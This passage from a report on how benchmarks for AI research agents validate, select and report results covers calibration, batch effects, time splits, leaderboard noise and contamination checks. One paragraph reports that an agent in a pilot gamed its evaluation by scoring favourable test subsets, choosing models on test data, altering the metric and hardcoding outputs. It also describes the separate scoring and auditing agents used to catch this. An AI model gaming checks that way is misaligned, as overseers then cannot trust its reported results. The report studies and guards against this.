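where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, p_b is the average predicted risk and y_b is the share of patients who had the outcome. The last column of the table shows how much higher the agents' reported validation scores were than their test scores, on the 11 tasks scored by AUC or by a similar measure for survival.

| | Average test score | Calibration error | Validation minus test |
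|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models with fixed settings | 0.487 | 0.027 | |
| Autoresearch | 0.518 | 0.075 | +0.008 |
| Codex | 0.517 | 0.086 | +0.006 |
| AIDE | 0.474 | 0.128 | +0.047 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.355 | 0.072 | +0.012 |

AI Scientist v2 would have averaged 0.467 without its 12 invalid submissions, which counted as zero.

Codex and Autoresearch each beat the simple models on 14 of 15 tasks, and their validation scores were nearly right. But their predicted risks were about three times as far off as those of the simple models. 75% of the excess error came from the 14% of valid runs in which the agent averaged the ranks that several models gave each patient and submitted the result as a probability. Averaged ranks have a mean of about 50%, while only about 11% of the hospital stays in the diabetes task led to a return, so the predictions for that task would be about 39 points too high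 on average. This doesn't lower the agent's AUC, which depends only on the order of the patients.

Another 18% of the excess came from runs in which the agent gave rare outcomes extra weight in training and did not correct the probabilities afterwards.

Agents can avoid these errors when someone asks them to. Zhou and colleagues repeated the diabetes task with two other objectives, and 11 of 12 runs were valid each time:

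| Objective given to the agents | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.676 | 0.172 |
| Brier score | 0.640 | 0.061 |
| AUC and calibration error | 0.683 | 0.016 |

The Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, measures both ranking and calibration. AIDE's averages were poor because two of its runs failed. The other nine had an AUC of 0.688 and a calibration error of 0.005. In one failed run, AIDE built features from patient identifiers, which the organisers had left in the training data but removed from the test data. The program filled the gaps in the test data with averages and reached an AUC of 0.442, worse than guessing. A validation set of new patients without identifiers would have exposed the problem.

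### What a patient-level split cannot detect

Suppose half of a collection of scans comes from a cancer centre, where 70% of scans show a tumour, and half from a general hospital, where 10% do. The two hospitals crop their images differently. A model that has learned only to recognise the cropping can label every scan from the cancer centre as a tumour and every other scan as healthy. It will be right 80% of the time, even on new patients, because they come from the same two hospitals, but it will be useless at a third hospital.

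The Kaggle brain scans could allow something like this, because they come from three sources with different shares of tumours. Vangala and colleagues trained a model only on file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It distinguished scans with tumours from those without with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, about as well as two standard image networks. Those networks are not given the file properties, so this does not prove that they rely on the source. But it shows how strongly the source predicts the diagnosis, and an image's framing and brightness can reveal its source. Laboratory batches can leave similar traces.

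A patient-level split also fails to detect a model that uses a patient's later data to make earlier predictions. In the three tasks on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a model has to raise hourly alarms using only earlier measurements, but the test file contains each patient's whole stay. Zhou and colleagues deleted the later hours and reran 13 programs written by AIDE and AI Scientist v2. Alarms for earlier hours changed in three programs, all by AIDE, so those programs had used data from later hours.

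### Other hospitals, cohorts and years

External validation tests a model on patients from another hospital, cohort or period, which can reveal whether it relies on patterns specific to its training population. Five of the Auto-MD-bench tasks do this, and each has an internal counterpart whose training and test patients come from the same population. The last two columns show the external score as a share of the internal score, after rescaling. The first three rows use AUC or its equivalent for survival analysis, and the sepsis rows use a score that rewards timely alarms.

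| Test patients | Codex, internal | Codex, external | Share kept, Codex | Share kept, simple models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, another cohort | 0.694 | 0.693 | 99% | 100% |
| Breast cancer, later diagnoses | 0.862 | 0.872 | 103% | 99% |
| Deaths in intensive care, new hospitals | 0.877 | 0.875 | 100% | 99% |
| Sepsis, new hospital | 0.446 | 0.231 | 52% | 52% |
| Sepsis, new hospital, with 500 of its patients in training | 0.446 | 0.299 | 67% | 65% |

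The comparisons for later breast cancer diagnoses and intensive care are the cleanest because the internal and external versions use the same test patients. In the intensive care task, the agent could train on other patients from the test patients' hospitals only in the internal version. This made almost no difference, so an ordinary patient-level split would have correctly estimated performance at new hospitals.

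For sepsis, it would have been badly wrong. Part of the drop may have occurred because the external test includes only patients from the second hospital, who may be harder to predict, while the internal test includes patients from both. But the last two rows use the same test patients, and adding 500 labelled patients from the second hospital raised Codex's score from 0.231 to 0.299. Differences between the hospitals therefore probably caused some of the drop. The simple models and AIDE also improved, while Autoresearch fell from 0.268 to 0.253.

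An agent can prepare for such a change by making its validation set resemble the new population, for example by holding out a hospital or an intensive care unit, or by using labelled patients from the new hospital if it has them. On the breast cancer cohort task and the two external sepsis tasks, Codex and Autoresearch each did this in 89% of valid runs, compared with 33% for AIDE and 40% for AI Scientist v2. Across the five external tasks, Codex and Autoresearch also kept about as much of their scores as the simple models did, while the other two kept 8 to 9 percentage points less on average. Better validation may not be the reason, because the validation percentages come from at most nine runs per agent and the agents differ in many other ways.

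## Laboratory batches and time windows: stratifying or holding out whole batches

Even after a patient-level split, samples from different patients may share a laboratory plate, a machine run or a day of processing. These batches differ for reasons unrelated to biology, such as one plate sitting at room temperature longer than another or a technician opening a new bottle of reagent halfway through the week. Biologists call the resulting differences in measurements batch effects. According to RSI-Bench's *Batch-integrated cell embedding from scATAC-seq peaks (PBMC)*, an exercise for AI agents, batch effects can dominate single-cell data and obscure the biology.

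A batch-stratified split puts the same share of every batch into the training, validation and test sets, so it measures how well a model does on new samples from batches it was trained on. A whole-batch holdout keeps some batches out of training to measure how well the model does on a new batch.

### A rule that reads only the plate

Suppose a laboratory processes 400 samples on four plates of 100. On plates A and B, 80% of the samples come from people with a disease, and on C and D 20% do. The organisers stratify the split by taking 60 samples from each plate for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing, keeping each plate's share of diseased samples the same in all three sets.

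Suppose a rule calls every sample on plates A and B diseased and every sample on C and D healthy. It is right about 16 of the 20 validation samples from each plate, or 64 of 80 (80%). The test set has the same make-up, so the rule scores 80% there too. If the laboratory then runs new plates on which half the samples are diseased, the rule is right half the time, because it gives every sample on a plate the same answer.

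A second model uses a real biological marker and is right about 75% of diseased samples and 75% of healthy ones on any plate:

| | Validation | Test | New balanced plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate rule | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Marker model | 75% | 75% | 75% |

An agent guided by the validation score would choose the plate rule, and the test score would seem to confirm the choice.

A model with access to both the plate and the marker would do no better. Of the 100 samples on plate A, the marker misclassifies 20 of the 80 diseased ones as healthy and correctly classifies 15 of the 20 healthy ones. Most of the samples it classifies as healthy are therefore diseased, so predicting "diseased" for them is still most accurate. On these four plates, the most accurate model doesn't use the marker. It doesn't need a plate label either if the plates differ visibly, for example in brightness.

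Stratifying makes the validation and test scores agree, but a model can still use the plate as a shortcut. Suppose another model is right 90% of the time on A and B and 70% on C and D. If a random split happens to draw 60% of the validation samples from A and B but only 40% of the test samples, the model scores 82% on validation and 78% on the test without any overfitting. Under a stratified split, it scores 80% on both.

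### Too few plates

The organisers could instead train on A and C and validate on B and D. A model that has only memorised A and C must then guess an answer for each new plate. It scores 80% if it calls B diseased and D healthy, 20% if it does the reverse, and 50% if it gives both plates the same answer. The average score is 50%, but each model has a one in four chance of scoring 80%. An agent that tries five such models with independent guesses has a 76% chance of finding at least one that scores 80%.

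The validation set has 200 samples from only two plates, and the number of plates limits how precisely organisers can estimate the effect of this kind of shortcut. They can hold out different plates in turn and look at the spread of scores, but a precise estimate requires more plates.

Holding out plates can also fail to reveal the shortcut. If plates A and B both came from a cancer hospital that uses its own sample tubes, a model trained on A may recognise samples on B by the traces the tubes leave. The organisers would then have to hold out a whole hospital.

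It is better to prevent the problem in the laboratory by putting equal shares of diseased and healthy samples on every plate. Researchers can try to remove batch effects by calculation afterwards, but this can also remove real biological differences. Suppose the marker measures 10 in diseased samples and 0 in healthy ones, with no batch effect, and the average is 8 on plate A and 2 on plate C. After a researcher subtracts each plate's average, diseased samples on A have values of 2 and healthy samples on C have values of −2, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 4. For this reason, Mueller, Luecken and Strobl judge correction methods both on how well they remove batch effects and on how well they keep biological variation.

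### BioML-bench

BioML-bench is a set of 24 biomedical tasks for AI agents, five of them on single cells. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) used it to test a team of nine agents that share results and criticise each other's proposals. The agents see validation scores as they work, but the test labels and grading files stay outside their workspace. The paper compared the team with Karpathy's Autoresearch and with Biomni, a biomedical agent, giving each four hours on one GPU per single-cell task.

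Their summary describes the single-cell validation sets as "batch or site stratified holdouts", which could mean either kind of split. The entries for the individual tasks are clearer. In this table, lower scores are better for the two tasks marked "error", and higher scores are better for the others:

| Task | Validation data | Biomni | Autoresearch | AutoScientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a cell's surface proteins (error) | Held-out site or donor batches | 0.591 | 0.644 | 0.697 |
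| Label cell types | One held-out batch | 0.954 | 0.975 | 0.964 |
| Predict responses to drugs (error) | Random 20% within the training cell types | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.772 |
| Find signals between cells | Random 20% of 81 labelled pairs | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.924 |
| Find genes with spatial patterns | Labelled genes from another brain region | 0.650 | 0.689 | 0.696 |

Protein prediction and cell labelling hold out whole batches for validation, and the other three tasks do not split by batch. The summary is also imprecise about images. It describes validation as holding out patients, but the entry for a task with 174,464 labelled tissue images describes a random split.

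Gao and colleagues do not say whether the test sets also consist of unseen batches. The cell-labelling task is named after Open Problems, a public collection of single-cell benchmarks. The original version there puts different batches in the training and test sets, and BioML-bench may have kept that split.

On average, AutoScientists reached the 88th percentile of the public leaderboards for the five tasks, Autoresearch the 86th and Biomni the 78th. The two-point lead over Autoresearch comes entirely from the drug task, where a slightly lower error put AutoScientists at the 90th percentile instead of the 80th. Autoresearch scored better on both tasks with held-out batches, but the percentiles don't reflect this because both agents were at the 100th on each. The results tables list only test scores, so they do not show how well validation on a held-out batch predicted them.

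When only one batch is held out, agents can also tune their models to its peculiarities. AutoScientists repeats a training run with a second random seed when an improvement is small enough to be noise. This guards against luck in training but not against tuning to the batch, because both runs are scored on the same one.

The mismatch between validation and test is clearer in the drug task. Agents train on T cells, regulatory T cells and natural killer cells, then are tested on predicting responses in B cells and myeloid cells. The validation rows come from the same three cell types as the training rows, so a model can score well on them by learning how those cells behave. An agent could imitate the test more closely by training on two of the cell types and validating on the third. That would probably still be easier than the test, since natural killer cells are more like T cells than myeloid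 cells are.

The signalling task has a different weakness. Its score depends on the 5% of pairs that the model ranks highest, which is a single pair in a validation set of about 16.

### BioXArena

*BioXArena* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger benchmark of 76 tasks with hidden test labels. Agents have two hours and one graphics processor per task. The best of the 11 agent set-ups tested averaged 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1.

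Ten of BioXArena's tasks concern single cells. Its public catalogue describes one as predicting cell types in "unseen batches", which is a whole-batch holdout. Another is to identify the developmental stage of retinal cells after correction for batch effects, but the catalogue does not specify whether the same batches appear in training and test. Nor does it specify how the organisers split the data for the eight perturbation tasks, most of which concern how cells respond to drugs or gene edits. It refers readers to a separate description file for each task.

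Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues (2026), in *BioDyad*, later ran several agents on all 76 tasks. With the language model GPT-5.6-sol, and with failed runs counted as zero, the average scores were:

| Agent | Single-cell tasks | Perturbation tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 0.288 | 0.291 | 0.472 |
| Biomni | 0.652 | 0.404 | 0.605 |
| BioXArena's own harness | 0.786 | 0.517 | 0.685 |
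| MLEvolve | 0.798 | 0.597 | 0.715 |
| BioDyad | 0.861 | 0.776 | 0.738 |

These averages cannot show how well the agents handle new batches, because the task with unseen batches is only one of ten in its column. BioDyad picks the program with the best validation score and retrains it on all the labelled data. For the unseen-batch task, that score is a fair guide only if the program held out whole batches for validation. Du and colleagues do not report a separate comparison of validation splits.

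RSI-Bench documents a stricter test. An agent gets labelled cells from some experiments and unlabelled cells from another, which differs in laboratory, protocol and batch. The harness then runs the agent's program, unchanged, on cells from an experiment the agent has never seen. According to the task description, methods that seem to work when both sets of cells come from one protocol do much worse on a new one.

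### Holding out a tissue

For perturbation tasks, organisers also have to decide which biological groups to hold out. A test might use a new drug, a new kind of cell, or just a new pairing of a known drug with a known cell. *Reading the Cell, Designing the Cure* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three. Its model, which is not an agent, proposes drug molecules from a cell's gene activity before and after treatment.

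The data come from cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing for years. Holding out one lung cancer line would be a weak test if similar lung lines stayed in training. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted the lines by tissue and tumour type. They held out whole groups, so if lung is in the test set, no lung line is in the training set. For new drugs, they used a scaffold split.

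On measurements averaged over many cells, the results were:

| Split | Similarity to the real drug | Distance from the reference molecules | Error in the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.823 | 6.8 | 0.233 |
| Unseen cell lines | 0.913 | 13.6 | 0.293 |
| Unseen drugs | 0.772 | 9.5 | 0.487 |

The effects in the last column are estimates from a second model. Lower values are better in both that column and the distance column. Judged by the last column, unseen cell lines were somewhat harder than a random split, and unseen drugs were much harder. But the proposed molecules resembled the real drugs more closely for unseen cell lines than for the random split.

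This doesn't show that unfamiliar tissue helps the model, because the three test sets contain different examples, and the one with unseen cell lines may happen to include drugs that are easier to reproduce. Holding out tissues also allows the same drugs to appear in both the training and test sets, so the model may recognise a drug's typical effect and recall its structure. A good score on this split is evidence that the model can handle new tissues, but not that it can design new drugs.

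### The KDD Cup and a change that validation would have rejected

Periods of time can act like batches. In the KDD Cup 2026, a data-mining contest, Tencent supplied 34.82 million click records, and contestants predicted which clicks led to a purchase. *Dense Feature Representation over Sequence Modeling* (Zhang and Ji, 2026) describes the tenth-place entry. Zhang and Ji validated on the last 10% of the blocks in the data file, but the blocks were not in time order, so the validation clicks came from the same period as the training clicks. The test clicks came from a separate export.

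The full model had an AUC of 0.842 on validation and 0.828 on the test. The contest's official starting model already had a gap of 0.015 between the two. Over the next 15 changes, the validation score rose by 0.0138 and the test score by 0.0146. Most of the gap therefore existed before tuning began, and it probably comes from differences between the two exports.

A constant gap would not affect which model an agent chose. However, three of the 15 changes lowered the validation score and raised the test score. Two of them lowered the validation score by only 0.00005. The clearest case was a regulariser, an addition to training that discourages the model from memorising rare identifiers, such as user or product IDs.

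| | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the regulariser | 0.84150 | 0.82660 |
| After the regulariser | 0.84119 | 0.82723 |
| Change | −0.00031 | +0.00063 |

Suppose a product sells unusually well for a few weeks. A model that memorises the product's identifier will do better on other clicks from those weeks, including the validation clicks. In another export, the product may have stopped selling or be missing. The regulariser reduces the model's advantage within the period but improves its predictions outside it.

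An agent loop that keeps a change only when the validation score improves would have removed the regulariser and built every later model without it. A team like AutoScientists, which keeps a list of failed directions to avoid repeating them, might never have tried the regulariser again. The one-bit Ladder would have returned "not improved" and led to the same decision.

The differences are small. When Zhang and Ji retrained one model with a different seed, its test score moved by 0.00044, so they treat differences within 0.0004 as noise. The drop in validation score is inside that range, and the gain in test score is only slightly outside it. Removing the regulariser from the finished model lowered the test score by 0.00089, which is some further evidence that it helps. They also saw the reverse pattern in four runs from an earlier round of the contest. Giving the model more room to store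 identifiers raised the validation score and lowered the test score, so a loop guided by validation would have accepted a harmful change.

Validation was still a good guide to large improvements. The three changes that lowered the validation score brought only about a tenth of the total test gain. Zhang and Ji had never seen the two scores disagree when a change lowered the validation score by more than 0.0004. They therefore rejected, without submitting them, three other ideas that lowered it by between 0.0012 and 0.0038. This was sensible given the limit of three submissions a day, but nobody knows how those ideas would have done on the test.

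The usual remedy is a time-based split, which trains the model on earlier records and validates it on later ones. It may need a gap before the export date, because a person who clicks on Monday may not buy until Friday, and a click from the last few days can look like a failure when it isn't. Zhang and Ji re-split their training data by time. The new validation score was close to the test score, but it was still misleading about the regulariser, which lowered it by 0.0006. They conclude that the two exports differed in more than time order, much as two laboratories can differ in more than their plates.

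In the end, they used the contest leaderboard to decide which changes to keep, which turned the test set into a second validation set. They report no score on clicks held out from those decisions.

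## How the final test result is chosen and reported

In 2025, 149 teams registered for a competition to improve AI agents that answer maintenance questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults in a chiller a given sensor can detect. The competition had a public leaderboard and a hidden final test. On one of its two tracks, the public ranking did not predict the ranking on the hidden test.

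### A public leaderboard that failed to predict the hidden test

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which all teams used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. On the planning track, teams could change how the agent writes its plan, and on the execution track, they could change how it carries out a fixed plan. The leaderboard showed the percentage of 11 public scenarios that the agent completed, as judged by a language model. At the end, the organisers ran each team's best public submission on 11 hidden scenarios.

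Only about two dozen teams ever got a public score above zero, so the comparison rests on far fewer than 149:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Distinct public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the teams rank in the same order on both tests, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. On the execution track, the public leader fell from eight completed scenarios to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven.

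Thirteen teams are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the same correlation between public and hidden scores, and calls the result only suggestive.

Noise alone could explain it. Each scenario is worth 9.1 points, and a score near 50% on 11 scenarios has a standard error of up to 15 points. Suppose the teams' true success rates varied with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected correlation between the two tests would then be

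5² / (5² + 15²) = 0.10,

and 13 teams would produce −0.13 or lower about one time in four. The execution teams may well have been that similar, since they shared a language model and a plan, and most of their code used variants of one strategy, catching bad outputs and falling back on something safer.

A change of subject is a less likely explanation. The hidden scenarios listed in the paper's appendix are close variants of the public ones, mostly about the same chiller, although the paper describes them as coming from unseen asset classes.

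The planning track has a different problem, an average drop of 11.3 points. Taking each team's best public submission would cause a drop like this, because the best score is partly luck. The organisers used the same rule on the execution track, where the average fell by only 1.4 points, but most teams' scores there varied much less between submissions, so luck raised their best scores less.

The hidden test also made up only 30% of each track's final score, while the public score made up 60%. A text-matching measure was supposed to supply the other 10%, but the organisers left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points. The winner, Smart Maintenance Crew, completed five of the 11 hidden scenarios on each track and finished 0.2 points ahead of the second team. BlueCube, in fourth place, completed six on planning and seven on execution,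 so it would have beaten the winner if only the hidden test had counted.

The top two teams would have swapped places if the text-matching measure had been on the right scale, or if the tracks had been given equal weight. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

### Five runs and four possible results

A developer who runs the same agent several times has a similar freedom in choosing what to report. Suppose the test scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The earlier calculation for 100 equal models works here too, with a multiplier of 1.16 for five runs instead of 2.51, so the best of five should look 2.3 points better than the average run:

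| Runs | Expected lead of the best run over the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |

If one developer reports the best of five and another reports an average, two identical agents will appear to differ by 2.3 points. Here is a set of five runs with about that spread:

| Run | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9% | 78.4% |
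| 2 | 83.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 80.2% | 77.6% |

The developer could truthfully report any of four numbers:

| Reported result | Test score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.0% | The average outcome of a single run |
| Median | 80.5% | A typical single run |
| Self-selected | 81.2% | Five runs, keeping the one with the best validation score |
| Best of five (oracle) | 82.3% | Five runs, keeping the one with the best test score |

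The self-selected result fairly describes what a user can get by paying for five runs, but no user can get the oracle result. Any competing agent compared with the self-selected result should also have five runs.

The choice between mean and median matters most when a run goes badly wrong. If run 5 had scored 50% instead of 77.6%, the mean would fall to 74.5% and the median would stay at 80.5%. Someone who plans to run the agent once would want to know about the 50% run. When no run goes wrong, the mean is slightly more precise. With five normally distributed runs and a standard deviation of 2 points, its standard error is 0.9 points, compared with 1.1 for the median.

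### Medians and failed runs

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tests ten language models on four recent Kaggle contests, with time limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, and scores their submissions on hidden labels. For each model, contest and time limit, it reports the median of the earliest five successful runs. Because the runs must be the earliest five, nobody can keep running a model until it has five good scores to report.

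That rule counts only successful runs, so a model that fails to produce a valid submission half the time gets the same median as one that never fails, if their successful runs are equally good. Pinchuk therefore also publishes success rates and the spread of scores. The spread can be large. On a task to forecast visits to shops, GLM 4.7 Flash's 20-minute runs had a median error of 0.108, but the middle half of those runs had errors between 0.070 and 0.222. The best model's median was 0.065.

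The headline ranking reintroduces some best-of-k inflation because, for each contest, it uses a model's best test score across the three time limits. If a model were equally good at all three limits and each median had a standard error of 1.1 points, the best of the three would be about 0.9 points too high on average. The inflation would be larger for a model whose scores vary more. Pinchuk also reports averages over all time limits, which avoid this inflation.

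Repeating failed runs can inflate results too. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) retries a run only if the infrastructure failed, for example because a connection dropped. Retrying runs in which the agent gave a poor answer would turn the benchmark into a best-of-N search. The paper reports the number of attempts for each result and gives totals with and without retries.

### Separate data for the final choice

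In *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the server, rather than the agent, chooses which version of the agent's work gets the final test. The agents write programs that control simulated systems, such as a two-legged walking robot. An agent has 128 practice episodes per task and sees detailed feedback on each. When these run out, the server tests every working version of the program on 16 hidden validation cases and picks the one with the highest average score. If two versions tie, it picks the later one. The server then runs the chosen version on 32 other cases and reports its average score on them.

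The 16 cases serve the same purpose as AIRA2's separate selection set, so luck in picking the winner does not inflate the result on the other 32. When GPT-5.5 worked on the walking robot, its best score during the run was 271 and its reported score was 248.9. But the protocol does not measure how well an agent would choose among its own programs, and agents on MLE-bench lost many of their medals at that step.

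Each result also comes from a single run, so nobody can tell how much it would change if the agent started again. The overall ranking makes this worse because it uses only the order of the scores on each task. It gives Claude Opus 4.7's narrow win over GPT-5.5 on a task with a four-legged robot (990.1 to 989.6) the same weight as its large loss on the walking robot (−15.8 to 248.9).

*Strategist*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), divides the data four ways. Its agent designs procedures that tell small language models how to work through a question, for example by writing three answers and taking a vote. The four parts differ in what the agent sees:

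| Part | Size | What the agent sees | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Up to 100 | Scores and full working | Improving the procedures |
| Validation | Up to 100 | Total scores only | Checking each round |
| Hidden | Up to 100 | Nothing during the search | Picking the final procedure |
| Test | 200 | Nothing | The reported result |

Lu and colleagues also chose the baseline for comparison by training score. They ran 18 existing methods in six configurations each, or 108 baselines per benchmark, and compared the agent's test score with that of the baseline that scored best in training. Picking the baseline with the best test score would have given an oracle result. At 74% accuracy, a score on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the best of 108 equally good baselines with independent errors would score nearly 8 points above its true accuracy. The real baselines differ in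 quality and often fail on the same questions, so the actual inflation would be smaller.

The agent's procedures averaged 74.7% across 30 benchmarks, compared with 74.0% for the baseline picked on training data, and cost 39% less to run. The accuracy gain is small enough to be luck, and Lu and colleagues call it a match. The comparison may still slightly favour the agent, because it had up to 300 questions for developing and choosing a procedure, while the baseline was chosen using at most 100.

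### Separate agents for scoring and auditing

Hidden data help only if the agent cannot reach them or misreport the score. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which an agent received scientific papers with their original code and data and tried to improve the published results. The agent gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks. It reported scores on a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose models, altered the metric, or wrote the final outputs directly into its program.

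The main study, AGENT4SCI, first rebuilt each task by reproducing the published result, fixing the data splits and moving the test set where the agent could not access it. For the two benchmarks that needed a new validation set, it took one from the training data. In each run, one agent improved the model, a second scored it on the test set, and a third checked the run for misconduct.

Four agents attempted 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks, with 12 hours and eight GPUs per run. The auditors flagged none of the runs. Other agents audited half the runs again and reached the same conclusions, and the auditors caught every known case of cheating from the pilot. This is good evidence that the protocol works, but the researchers changed the tasks, the access and the scoring together, so they cannot tell which change mattered most.

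The average improvements over the published results were:

| Agent | Average relative improvement |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.4% |

Two benchmarks account for more than half of Claude Opus's average improvement. It improved a model of power grids by 64.4% and models that analyse images of Mars by 46.4%. Its average improvement on the other 18 benchmarks was about 5.4%, so the median would probably have been lower than the overall average.

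Zhong and colleagues also report that agents beat the published result on every benchmark. This claim holds for the best of four agents on each benchmark, chosen by test score. On one protein-mutation benchmark, the best gain was only 1.1%, and the best of four runs of an unchanged model might show a similar gain by luck. Checking this would require repeated runs.

### How much one test case is worth

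More runs reduce the luck that comes from the agent, but they do nothing about the luck in which cases the test contains. For a test in which each case is a pass or a fail, the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of cases:

| Test cases | Value of one case | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 25 points |
| 8 | 12.5 | 17.7 |
| 11 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| 19 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
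| 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) used language models to repeatedly rewrite other models' instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts. Most of the held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case moved the score by 12 to 25 points. Wahi considers sets this small useful only for detecting gross failures, and used no held-out set for collections of fewer than 20 cases.

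The largest collection had 100 cases, with 19 held out. One round of rewriting raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the other 81 cases and by 10.5 points on the 19. The held-out gain was only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged collection could change the result by one. The gain may be real, but the close match between the two figures adds little evidence for it. Wahi, however, thinks the match is unlikely to be a coincidence and would defend it as evidence of real improvement.

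Tuning on a small set is just as risky. Wahi adjusted an automatic judge of code quality until it gave the same score as human experts on 80% of 15 code directories. On all 54 directories, it agreed with the reference scores 51.9% of the time. Part of that drop may be because a language model produced the reference scores for the other 39.

Ranks can hide this uncertainty. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that close ranks on agent leaderboards often do not support naming a winner. *CoArena* (2026) proposes a leaderboard that gives each agent a range of ranks. In its example, the top agent has a rating of 1140 and the next has 1050, but their 95% intervals overlap, so the leaderboard lists them as "1 to 2" and "1 to 3". An agent with fewer than 30 comparisons gets no rank.

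A rank also depends on who else entered. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a contest whose live leaderboard grew from about 1,040 to 1,630 teams while the researchers were competing, so the researchers compare all their scores with one frozen version of 1,458 teams. The final test leaderboard has 807 teams, including 190 that never appeared on the validation leaderboard and mostly did badly. A team in 100th place is in the top 12.4%. Without the 190, only four of which are in the top 100, the same team would be in the top 15.6%.

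### What a gap between validation and test can reveal

A gap between validation and test scores can result from luck, overfitting or mismatched data. If the organisers have kept a closely matched test set private, the gap can also reveal that a model was trained on released validation data.

Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, set this up for questions about Thai law. They divided 1,670 court cases into a public validation set of 498, a test set of 500 that they never publish, and a reserve of 672. The validation and test sets each have about 30 cases from almost every one of the 17 areas of law, and a similar share of cases in which the law has since changed. To check that the sets matched, they scored 13 models on both. Each model's two scores differed by 0.05 points on average, and never by more than 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 10.

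These differences give a baseline for new models. If a model scored 6.2 on validation and 5.1 on the test, its gap of 1.1 points would be about seven times the largest in the baseline, and the obvious explanation would be training on the validation cases. A gap of 0.2 would be harder to interpret, because most newer entries answered each question only once, while the 13 baseline models answered three times. Comparing the two scores also cannot detect exposure to the original court decisions for both sets, since that would raise both scores.

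The method depends on the baseline. *MMLU-CF* (2024), a test of general knowledge, used the same idea and found, before releasing its validation set, that 96% of the differences between validation and test scores were below one point. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for using software tools, published half of its 1,000 tasks and afterwards reported that models scored from 0.8 points lower to 9.6 points higher on the public half than on the private half. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher and open-source models 3.8. Nearly every model did better on the public half, so that half may simply be easier. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a reason to look closer, not as evidence of contamination.

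A high correlation between validation and test scores does not rule out overfitting to the validation set. In *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), validation and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 before the data became public. If every model later gained ten points on the validation set by training on it, the correlation would stay the same.

### Test sets that turn into validation sets

Researchers can overfit to the test set even when the agent follows every rule within a run. Suppose a team tries ten versions of its harness on a benchmark and publishes the one with the best test score. The team has then used the test set as a validation set for the harness, even if no agent ever saw a score. The next team reads the paper, keeps what worked and tries ten more versions. As this repeats across the field, published results act as a validation leaderboard that updates slowly.

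In AGENT4SCI, Zhong and colleagues studied where their agents went wrong, then wrote extra instructions for planning research and managing experiments. These instructions raised Claude Opus's average improvement from 10.4% to 20.1% and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. The researchers had found the weaknesses in runs on the same benchmarks, so the instructions may suit those benchmarks better than new ones. A test on new tasks would show how much of the gain carries over.

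This kind of reuse does not always do much harm. As the Kaggle section explained, ImageNet models scored lower on newly collected images mostly because those images were harder, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, takes the drop as evidence of overfitting. Researchers needed a new test set to find out that reuse had done little harm.

Organisers can supply new cases in several ways. Akarajaradwong and colleagues plan to use their 672 reserve cases if the test set leaks. Pinchuk chose Kaggle contests that began after the language models' training data ended. This approach works only until newer models arrive.

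Trashchenkov's *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* has 41 kinds of engineering task. A program makes new cases by changing values in public ones, such as the properties of a network or the location of a fault, and uses a private seed to choose the new values. It keeps a case only if a reference method can solve it and small changes to that solution don't improve the score. Anyone can inspect the program, but only the organisers know the new cases. They publish only total scores because an individual answer could reveal a case.

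Generated cases easily prevent memorised answers from helping, since a new seed produces a new test. They help less against overfitting to the kinds of task, because the hidden test uses the same 41 kinds that are public, and a harness can be tuned to them.

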